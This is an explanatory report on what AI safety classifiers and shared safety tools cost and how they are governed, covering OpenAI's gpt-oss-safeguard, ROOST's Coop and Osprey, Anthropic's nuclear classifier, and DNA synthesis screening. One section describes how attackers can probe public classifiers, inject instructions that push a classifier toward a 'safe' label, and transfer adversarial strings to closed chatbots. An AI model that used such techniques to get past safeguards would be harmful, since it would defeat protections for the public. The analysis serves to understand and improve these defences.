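| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The open classifier almost always failed when it had to work out how a large set of rules affected one another. It came much closer to matching GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models available in mid-2026, when the researchers gave it one rule at a time along with any related exceptions. A small developer could do the same but would need many more calls to the model.

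All the scores look low because they require a perfect list of broken rules, and a conversation broke about six on average. The benchmark may favour closed models slightly, because Zhang and colleagues used four of them, including GPT-5.4, to write the material and vote on the correct answers. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

OpenAI also keeps a better classifier, Safety Reasoner, for its own use. In an internal test, models had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner did this for 52.2% of texts, the larger open gpt-oss-safeguard model for 46.3%, and GPT-5 Thinking for 43.2%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025).

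The report tests classification only in English. Its test of other languages uses general knowledge questions, on which the larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably also classify Yoruba messages less accurately.

### A small developer's remaining bill

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard can run on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. The University of California San Diego offers it to its programmers. *Safety and security*, the university's Triton AI guide, shows them how to write a policy against requests for passwords or secret keys.

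A company without suitable hardware can pay a host to run the classifier. Apidog's *How to Use the GPT-OSS-Safeguard API* gives input prices from $0.075 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens. At the $0.075 input price, classifying a million messages would cost $52.50 for input and $60 for output, assuming 200 tokens per message, a 500-token policy, 200 tokens of reasoning and label for each message, and an output price of $0.30 per million tokens.

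Llama Guard 4 costs $0.18 per million tokens for both input and output on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. It outputs only a few tokens, but every prompt must include its list of categories. If it also received 700 tokens per message, it would cost slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Cost per million messages | Estimate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy at once | $113 |
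| Llama Guard 4 | $127 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 29 rules checked one at a time | $3,300 |
| People reviewing what the classifier flags | $800 to $6,400 |

The third row assumes each check uses as much text as the single check in the first row. The *SafePyramid* policies with exceptions have 29 rules on average, and checking one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard most on those policies. A developer that also checks the chatbot's answers would pay roughly twice as much for computing.

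Review costs more than computing because most messages are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages are harmful, and the classifier catches 92% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, as the larger Qwen3Guard did with plain Russian. It would flag 920 harmful messages and about 30,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 34 would be correct. Reviewing all the flagged messages at 30 seconds each and $25 an hour would cost about $6,400.

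That is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because Oblakov and colleagues chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about the history of fascism. With a tenth as many false alarms, review would cost about $800, still seven times the computing cost.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which a classifier flags a message, but will then miss more harmful messages. To choose that threshold, the developer needs labelled samples of its own traffic. The right threshold may differ between groups of customers. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests, but 26% of those typed with the wrong keyboard setting. The gpt-oss-safeguard model returns a label instead of a score, so its operator adjusts the wording of the policy and tests it again.

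OpenAI saves money by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the messages they flag to Safety Reasoner. If a first filter passed on 5% of messages, the $113 in the example would fall to about $6, plus the cost of the filter. Anything the filter missed would never reach the better classifier. Even so, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing for safety reasoning in some recent launches.

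Keeping the policy current also takes time. In March 2026 OpenAI published six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules. A small developer can start from these policies but still has to adapt and test them.

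### Letting a large developer run the classifier

OpenAI also offers a free hosted classifier, the Moderation API. It removes the computing bill and most of the engineering, but developers have to accept OpenAI's categories and send it their customers' messages, which a hospital or a competitor of OpenAI might not want to do. Developers still need their own reviewers.

A hosted service can also shut down. Meta closed its Llama API, which let developers use its models without running them, on 6 July 2026 while it was still in public preview, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026). Developers who download a classifier can keep using it after its maker stops supporting it.

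For some detectors, developers control who gets access but charge nothing. In November 2026 OpenAI launched an image classifier for child sexual abuse material that no hash list contains. Organisations must apply, and OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST provides free software for both tasks. The classifier is therefore a club good with no fee, though applicants must pay for the staff they need to qualify.

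### Why companies give classifiers away

OpenAI needed Safety Reasoner for its own products, so it had already paid for most of the work behind gpt-oss-safeguard. Like the large firm in the earlier example, it gained enough from a detector to build one alone. It can give away a slightly weaker version at little cost and keep its best tool private.

OpenAI also gets help from outsiders. It tested gpt-oss-safeguard with Discord, ROOST and two other organisations, then released it as a "research preview" to collect feedback. ROOST hosts a community where users of open safety models share policies and test results. After working on the teen policies, the non-profit everyone.AI wrote another policy on chatbots that encourage users to depend on them. OpenAI can use such work without paying for it.

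Publishing a classifier can also protect a company's other business. OpenAI presents its teen policies as part of making open-weight models safe to deploy, which gives developers worried about harm one less reason to avoid those models. The classifier may also help persuade regulators that open models need fewer restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that when Meta released a new open-weight model in August 2026, it also published an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed the regulation of open-source models. Companies rarely state such motives, so it is hard to know how much they matter.

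None of these motives requires a company to maintain its classifier for years. Muse Glimmer, released in August, was Meta's first open-weights model in the 16 months since Llama 4, and Meta's strongest model is now proprietary, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Llama Guard 4 is as old as Llama 4, and its age may partly explain its poor results in September 2026, since most of the classifiers that beat it are newer.

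OpenAI promises to incorporate users' feedback and work with ROOST's community on future releases, but *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* gives no schedule for them. Users can update a policy themselves, so they depend less on OpenAI than Llama Guard's users do on Meta, but they can't as easily teach the model new slang or new ways of disguising misuse.

Open licences let other people take over maintaining a classifier. Oblakov and colleagues made HiveTraceGuard-Pro by retraining a small open model from Alibaba, and it was faster than the other 14 classifiers in their detailed comparison. They published the model but not its training data or test code, so anyone who wants to update it without their help will have to collect new examples, which is much of the original cost.

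### Attackers can practise on a public classifier

An attacker who downloads a classifier can try thousands of versions of a prompt until one gets through. Doing this against a private classifier would require accounts and leave records in the provider's logs. The attacker can also use the public model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text will lower the prompt's score.

Published accuracy scores are a poor measure of this danger. Oblakov and colleagues chose their disguises in advance and did not test attacks designed for a particular classifier. Even so, the larger Qwen3Guard's miss rate rose from 8% to 15% when requests were disguised, and a patient attacker should get past it more often than these fixed disguises did.

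Classifiers that follow written instructions have another weakness, because the messages they check can contain instructions too. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model output "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI considers such tests less important here because it doesn't recommend using these models to chat with the public. But a classifier still reads what the public writes, and an attacker might use the same trick to make it return a "safe" label.

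Experiments on open models can also help attackers get past the safeguards of closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that seemingly nonsensical strings optimised to defeat open models also got past the safeguards of closed chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker might similarly use gpt-oss-safeguard to guess what Safety Reasoner would miss, since OpenAI developed both with the same approach.

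Defenders of publication reply that secrecy also hides mistakes from everyone else. Oblakov and colleagues could measure how much Llama Guard misses because Meta published it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) complain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on a few opaque child safety classifiers whose makers resisted calls for evidence that the classifiers work, and they welcome OpenAI's decision to publish evaluation details for its new image classifier. OpenAI (2026) reports results for different demographic groups and lists known limitations. It still controls who can use the classifier, so transparency does not always require releasing the weights.

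Defenders also reply that a developer can put private detectors behind the public one. OpenAI does this and also keeps some of its policies private. Operators of gpt-oss-safeguard can hide their own policies, so an attacker with the model still doesn't know exactly which rules it will apply. Developers keep their most sensitive detectors, such as those for nuclear and biological weapons, entirely secret.

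A start-up that relies only on an unmodified Llama Guard has no second layer of protection, and an attacker can test attacks on an exact copy of the classifier. The start-up is still safer than with no classifier, because most people who misuse a chatbot probably won't go to that trouble. Combining different public classifiers would force a careful attacker to defeat all of them at once, but it would also cause more false alarms.

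### Models that run without a classifier

A safety classifier is a separate program, so whoever runs an open-weight model can leave it off. Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card and needs no network connection, so Meta can't see how people use it. NVIDIA (2026) tells anyone deploying the model to "add appropriate guardrails", but a criminal can ignore that instruction.

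How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of practical questions that the AI Safety Fund helped pay for. Muse Glimmer scored 37% on it, according to NVIDIA's page, while expert virologists averaged about 22% in the original study. Answering written questions is much easier than making a virus, but a model on a home computer can evidently help with some of the troubleshooting.

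Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by training them to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a malicious user might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that these versions were still less capable than o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. That finding supported the decision to release gpt-oss, but open models have improved since. Meta's Muse Glimmer scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 14 for the company's previous open model.

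A free classifier makes it cheaper for companies that host open-weight models to check their customers' traffic. These checks protect against misuse by people who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. If a host skips the classifier because reviewing its alarms costs too much, a subsidy could persuade the host to use it. But funding for shared detection can't persuade someone to use a classifier if they run a model at home in order to misuse it.

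## ROOST: a non-profit that maintains open safety tools

Meta and OpenAI can stop updating their free classifiers at any time. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that launched in February 2025, turns companies' internal safety software into free tools. After release, it fixes bugs, writes instructions and helps people install the tools. Its founding partners provided more than $27 million for the first four years.

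### Taking over other companies' software

The idea for ROOST came partly from a bad experience with a vendor. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up whose software scanned other companies' services for abuse and spam. Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025). Discord, a chat service, was one of those customers and had to build its own tools from scratch. It helped to found ROOST in 2025.

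In July 2025 ROOST bought the technology of Cove, a start-up that ran a content-review service for companies including Notion. Donors paid for the purchase. Cove had run the software itself, so other organisations could not simply install it. ROOST spent several months rebuilding it and released the result, Coop, in February 2026, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Version 1.0 followed in June. Without this work, few small teams would have been able to use Cove's code, even if Cove had published it.

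ROOST's other main tool, Osprey, began as Discord's internal system for fighting spam and abuse. ROOST also runs a "model community" for open classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard. The classifiers' developers still train them, and ROOST helps people choose between them. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a free guide that covers factors such as accuracy and cost. ROOST published the guide with Musubi, which makes one of the classifiers, so the advice is not entirely neutral.

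### From a suspicious account to a human decision

Suppose someone opens an account on a messaging app and contacts fifty teenagers within an hour. The app sends Osprey a record of each event, such as the sign-up and every message, and Osprey applies rules that the app's staff have written. One rule might flag any new account that writes to more than 20 strangers in an hour. Osprey can act on obvious cases automatically, and investigators can use it to look for other accounts that behave the same way. ROOST says Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky.

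People judge the less obvious cases in Coop. When Coop 1.0 came out, it still ran separately from Osprey, so the app's engineers would have had to write the code that passes Osprey's flag to Coop. Coop can check the account's pictures against hash lists and send them to outside classifiers, such as Google's Content Safety API. Depending on the results, it acts automatically or queues the case for a human, according to ROOST's *User Guide*.

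A reviewer then opens the case, which includes information about the user's history, and decides what to do. The app can require the reviewer to name the policy that the user broke. Coop logs the decision, and the app can let the user appeal. If the pictures show child abuse, the reviewer can report them to NCMEC from within Coop, which automatically adds the user's IP address, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. Reports from AI companies often lack information like this that helps show where an offence took place.

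ROOST plans to connect the tools so that reviewers' decisions improve Osprey's rules. But each organisation runs its own copy, and neither tool sends warnings to other organisations. If someone caught on one app moves to another that uses Osprey, the second app has to detect them itself. Members of Lantern and the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, share what they know about offenders.

### What Coop costs a small team

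Kyodo, a messaging platform for online communities, has carried more than 700 million messages in two years. Its old review system could group reports only by user, which left a growing backlog, and its staff filed every NCMEC report by hand. Kyodo now runs Coop for $260 a month, all for servers and databases, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). ROOST says this is 60% less than the alternatives, which implies they would cost about $650 a month.

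Six reviewers use the system, and Kyodo handled roughly 5,600 cases in one week. If each case took 30 seconds and reviewers earned $25 an hour, as in the classifier estimate above, reviewing would cost about $5,000 a month, 19 times as much as running Coop. Free software therefore removes only a small part of a safety team's costs, although better queues should save reviewers time.

Kyodo sent NCMEC 19 reports in its first two weeks with Coop. ROOST attributes all 19 to the new system and writes that Kyodo would otherwise have missed these threats. This is hard to verify because Kyodo could already report cases by hand and there are no figures for the weeks before the change.

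Kyodo also needed help that a one-off release would not have provided. Coop's documentation was incomplete when Kyodo installed it, so volunteers from ROOST's community helped Kyodo's engineers find errors and reduce Coop's storage use. They fixed one problem within two days of Kyodo reporting it. ROOST also arranged a working session with NCMEC to improve the quality of Kyodo's reports. GIFCT also found that helping its members cost far more than running its database.

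ROOST says another advantage is control over data, because everything Kyodo uses for safety stays in Kyodo's own systems. However, in the set-up ROOST describes, Coop sends content to OpenAI's Moderation API. A company that doesn't want to share its users' messages with OpenAI would have to connect a different classifier.

### Who else uses the tools

Bluesky, Discord and the open messaging network Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. Notion stayed with Coop after using Cove. An unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that running its own copy of Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. That figure may not include the time its engineers spend on the system.

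Nearly all of this evidence comes from ROOST or its partners, who have reason to present the tools favourably. Nobody knows the total number of users, because anyone can download the software without telling ROOST. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop, which at least suggests interest beyond ROOST's own staff.

In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its register of open technology that governments and funders can adopt. The alliance reviewed matters such as licensing, documentation and privacy. The listing may help Coop win public money or public-sector users, but it does not show how well the software catches abuse.

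### Measuring child-abuse detectors

Coop depends on the detectors that a platform connects to it, and their makers' figures can be difficult to compare. OpenAI's new image classifier, which works with Coop, is a good example. Three early users each measured something different, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026):

| Company | Result |
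|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier found 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children |

The first result measures how often a flag is correct, and the third measures how much abuse the classifier finds. Moving the threshold can raise either figure while lowering the other. The second result also depends on when invideo AI chooses to ban people.

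OpenAI's own comparison is more useful because it applies two classifiers to the same kind of material. OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images for staff to review than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. But the comparison covers only OpenAI's own tools, so a small platform still can't tell whether Google's or Thorn's classifier would suit it better.

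On 10 November 2026 ROOST launched an independent study to fill this gap, run by Rebecca Portnoff, who has led data science at Thorn. The study will look for weaknesses in detection tools and produce a practical guide to evaluating them. ROOST has not yet announced any results.

Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that University of Bristol researchers found existing tools often perform worse on victims from under-represented backgrounds. A platform whose users live mainly in one region could therefore get much worse results than a global average suggests. Few platforms can lawfully hold the images needed to test this themselves, so most depend on a shared study.

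### Four years of money

The founding partners include four companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several philanthropies, such as the Knight and McGovern foundations. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) put total funding at more than $27 million for the first four years. A week later Columbia SIPA (2025), the school where ROOST started, reported over $28 million. After its first 100 days ROOST reported $28.5 million, including in-kind contributions.

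Spread over four years, $28.5 million comes to about $7.1 million a year, more than twice the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025. ROOST has not said how much of it is cash. If a quarter came in kind, ROOST would have about $5.3 million a year to spend. ROOST hasn't included its current spending in its announcements, but as a US public charity it has to file an annual tax return that should make this clearer.

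Companies might have made some of the in-kind contributions without ROOST. Roblox, a gaming platform, released a classifier for abusive voice chat in 2024, before ROOST launched. The classifier had nearly 22,000 downloads by the time Roblox promised an updated version as part of its support for ROOST, according to Roblox's *How Becoming a Founding Partner of a New Open-Source Initiative Is Key*. Founders also agreed to use ROOST's tools and contribute code back, Platformer reported. This resembles a give-to-get rule, except that companies that contribute nothing can also use the tools.

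ROOST's initial funding should last until early 2029. It does not appear to have announced a renewal or a major new funder, and according to its roadmap, some advanced features depend on "sustained resourcing and team growth". Schmidt is also linked to the AI Safety Fund through Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern Foundation has donated to it. If a few donors changed their priorities, several parts of AI safety could lose funding at once.

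### A board with few funders on it

ROOST's president, Camille François, wrote at the launch that it "is not a corporate membership organization" (François, in *Launching ROOST*). But Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, initially chaired its board. In December 2025, ROOST announced what it called its inaugural board, which did not include Smith.

Only one of the seven directors, Vincent Courson of Google, worked for a founding company. The others included Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang; Mozilla's president, Mark Surman; and Angela Lungati, who runs the open-source non-profit Ushahidi (François, *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*). Another director, Jamil Jaffer, is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in online safety, so some of its companies could compete with ROOST's free tools. Three more directors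 joined in 2026, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

Founding companies therefore have much less formal control than at GIFCT or the Frontier Model Forum. They still influence the software, for instance through Roblox, which co-chairs the technical advisory committee. An independent board is less likely to favour the funders' products, but companies may be less willing to keep paying for an organisation they don't control.

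### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Supporters of ROOST often compare it with the open-source projects that improved cybersecurity. One such project, OpenSSL, is a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. By 2014, about two-thirds of active websites ran on server software that commonly relied on it. Yet OpenSSL's foundation received only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who handled its finances. The foundation earned most of its income from consulting, and just one developer worked on OpenSSL full time.

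In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a feature that kept connections open. A browser could send the server a short message and ask for the same message back. The code did not check the message's true length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the key that protected the whole site. Anyone could have read the faulty code in the two years since its release, but making code open does not ensure that somebody checks it.

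In the days after the disclosure, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000. Marquess wrote that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers, which small gifts could never pay for. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative that month. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects.

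In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded the Core Infrastructure Initiative into the Open Source Security Foundation, a broader body that companies support through membership dues. OpenSSL now also earns money from sponsors and from companies that buy support contracts. Its code is still free, but businesses that depend on it provide most of the money to maintain it.

ROOST started before any disaster, with about seven times as much money as the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Maintenance alone might need only a fraction of that money. Assuming a developer costs $200,000 a year including benefits, six would cost $1.2 million a year. Split between the four founding companies, that comes to $300,000 each, which they can clearly afford and which is less than the Frontier Model Forum's average income per member.

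It is less certain that they would keep paying. The companies that rescued OpenSSL relied on it in their own products. Discord has a similar reason to maintain Osprey, but Google and OpenAI have their own review systems and could manage without Coop. The small teams that need Coop most are the least able to pay for it. Support contracts with larger users could cover part of the gap, and there is already some demand for paid help, since Musubi offers to run Coop for organisations that don't want to do it themselves.

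Any long-term budget also has to cover security. Coop handles abuse images and reports about named users, so a serious flaw could expose this material at every organisation that runs the software. As with OpenSSL, each organisation would have to install the fix itself, and ROOST has no list of all the organisations it would need to warn.

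## Detectors too sensitive to publish: nuclear and biological screening

ROOST can publish its software because the code contains nothing dangerous. A detector for weapons questions is harder to publish because its builders have to write down what someone trying to build a weapon might ask. An attacker who downloads Llama Guard can practise getting past it, but one who obtained a government's list of nuclear warning signs might also learn which technical problems matter most. Organisations that hold such lists need a way to let others benefit from them without disclosing them.

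### A nuclear classifier built with the government

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff do not know which questions come close to secret weapons work, and the NNSA, which does know, cannot read Claude's conversations as Anthropic can.

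According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, written at a classification level that allowed it to share them. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

Testing the classifier was difficult because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

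The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 80 almost half the time. As with other classifiers, even a 1% false positive rate would make most flags in real use false alarms.

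Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published an error rate for real traffic.

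Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published what the work cost. Each appears to have paid for its own part, with taxpayers covering the NNSA's experts and Anthropic covering its engineers and computing. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to take part, since earning a security agency's trust helps a company that wants government customers. The partnership began as an effort to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

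### What other developers can get

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and called its partnership with the NNSA a blueprint that any AI developer could use. It did not offer the finished classifier for download. Developers that follow the blueprint still have to persuade the NNSA to work with them, and the agency probably could not spend a year testing the models of every start-up that asked.

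Even large developers may find the blueprint hard to follow. Five months after Anthropic's offer, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) still described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build, partly because nuclear information is sensitive. The Forum considers nuclear misuse less urgent than biological misuse or hacking because physical barriers and long-established security rules already protect nuclear materials and facilities.

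The arrangement also depends on a company's relations with the government. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

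It is unclear whether the joint work on the classifier continued. Anthropic could keep running the version it had, but without the NNSA it would have no equally authoritative source of new warning signs. The MS-ISAC lost its federal support to budget cuts, but a company that relies on a security agency's knowledge can lose access to that knowledge over an unrelated dispute.

### What the safeguards cost to run

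Anthropic has published more about the running costs of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons even when users try to trick the model. The first version cut the success rate of such tricks from 86% to 4.4%, but it was expensive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares it with a successor:

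| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifier | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra monthly bill for a developer that spends $100,000 on computing | $23,700 | about $1,000 |

The last row is an illustration. The saving comes from running a cheap check before the expensive one, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. Anthropic's cheap check reuses calculations Claude already performs.

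A start-up that builds its product on Claude gets this protection without building or maintaining it. One that runs an open-weight model itself cannot install Anthropic's cheap check, because the check reads the inner workings of one particular model. It could build its own check or put a separate classifier in front of the model. Anthropic found that filtering requests to a larger model with one of its smaller models added about 25% to running costs. The same filter would double the running costs of a model that cost only a quarter as much to run. Small developers often use small models, so they may pay proportionally more for the same protection.

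Testing is another obstacle. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $170,000, not including the cost of the engineers who built it. Anthropic can spread this over its many customers, but a start-up with a few thousand customers would pay the same amount. The start-up would also need somebody who knew what to look for, and cheaper computing wouldn't remove that need.

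### How SecureDNA checks an order against a hidden list

Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a chatbot will usually still need DNA, which laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily check an estimated 80% of the world's production, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

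A complete list of sequences to look for would show readers which viruses scientists fear most. The customer's order may be secret too, since it can reveal a drug company's plans. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit, uses hashes to hide both the list and the order:

1. Software on the supplier's computer cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping pieces.
2. It scrambles each piece with a random number and sends the result to SecureDNA's key servers.
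3. The servers apply a secret key. The supplier's software then removes its random number, which leaves a hash that the servers have never seen.
4. The software sends the hashes to a database that holds only hashes of hazardous pieces, made with the same key.
5. The database reports whether any of them match and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

An ordinary hash would not keep the list secret, because the pieces are so short that a computer could hash huge numbers of possible sequences and work out which were on it. The secret key prevents this, and the key servers limit how many pieces anyone can check. SecureDNA also splits the key among several servers. In the arrangement Baum and colleagues describe, a thief would have to break into three of the five servers before SecureDNA next changed the key.

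Unlike PhotoDNA, SecureDNA finds only exact matches, so its builders, Baum and colleagues, add predicted variants of some hazards to the database in advance and remove pieces that also occur in harmless organisms. They tested the system on 67 million letters of genetic code from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the sequences, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial. A supplier would have far less to review than the chatbot operator in the earlier classifier example.

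Computing costs little. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year, and Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could handle the world's orders for five years. Those figures exclude the cost of the scientists who decide what belongs on the list. SecureDNA is free for suppliers and credits "several generous donations" on its website, as quoted in *Safeguarding DNA Synthesis*. Other companies can build it into their products, as Asimov has done with its genetic design software (Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner*).

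### IBBIS and the limits of an open tool

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), another Swiss non-profit, publishes a screening tool called the Common Mechanism. A supplier downloads the program and its databases and runs them on its own computer, so the order stays in-house. According to IBBIS's *commec-databases*, the program first looks for patterns typical of dangerous genes, then compares the order with proteins and genetic sequences from regulated organisms, and finally checks whether a match could be harmless.

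According to IBBIS, the tool catches more than 97% of hazardous proteins redesigned with AI and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of ordinary engineered sequences. Because anyone can read the databases, IBBIS has been reluctant to add hazards that are not already obvious. It also cannot make users install updates, whereas SecureDNA can update one central database. IBBIS has considered giving detailed information only to authorised users, or issuing licence keys that expire, but thinks it is unlikely to manage either without more money.

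Suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, including the large DNA manufacturer Dynegene, use the tool for free. Safety teams at leading AI companies also use it for free in their own tests, because its code and data are open.

Philanthropists paid for the tool's creation. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the paper that introduced it, credits Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving and the Peterson Foundation. IBBIS then maintained it with a general grant from its founding. IBBIS has never received money specifically for the tool, and in 2026 it asked donors for $206,000 to $420,500 to cover the next year. The lower figure would pay for one full-time developer, computing and some overheads. Without that money, IBBIS expected to stop active development in November 2026 and only maintain the existing tool.

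The minimum is less than half of what an average member pays the Frontier Model Forum each year. Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft AI and Meta signed an open letter about DNA screening alongside IBBIS, but IBBIS names no AI company among the tool's funders. The amount is small enough that any one of those companies could pay it alone, as the large firm did in the earlier example. Perhaps each assumes that a foundation will pay.

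Companies do contribute when somebody shares the cost. Sentinel Bio, a US non-profit biosecurity funder, offered to match up to $175,000 of industry contributions to a consortium that develops tests for screening tools. IBBIS had claimed more than 80% of the offer by 2026, according to its *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*. That money could not pay for the Common Mechanism itself.

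IBBIS also needs people to persuade suppliers to use the tool. Adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact, and IBBIS had secured only six months of funding for the employee who leads this work. It reports that every organisation behind the past quarter's main successes had met its staff in person.

### How a careless supplier undercuts a careful one

A supplier that screens has to review flagged orders, check who its customers are and sometimes turn them away. In an invented example, two suppliers each charge $100 for a gene that costs $90 to make, and screening adds $4 per order. The supplier that screens earns $6 and the one that doesn't earns $10. If the supplier that doesn't screen cuts its price to $96, it still earns $6, while the one that screens would earn only $2 at that price. Customers get the same DNA either way, and most have no reason to pay extra for a safeguard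 that protects the public.

As careful suppliers get better at screening, a malicious customer gains more from finding a careless one. Screening therefore resembles Varian's weakest-link case, though partial screening still helps if attackers cannot tell which suppliers check. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio set a 2030 goal that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, with enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily identify the rest. The consortium's estimated 80% is a share of the DNA produced, so a market could reach it while many small suppliers checked nothing.

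Paying for the software would not remove the careless supplier's advantage, because most of the $4 is likely to be staff time. A rule that bound every supplier would remove it, because careful and careless suppliers would both pay the $4 and the careful one could no longer lose customers by screening. This probably explains why major American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. They may also gain if the rules burden smaller rivals, and Hopkins warns that the industry could capture its regulator (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

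### What governments require

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

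- screen every order of 50 or more letters with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers' identities
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

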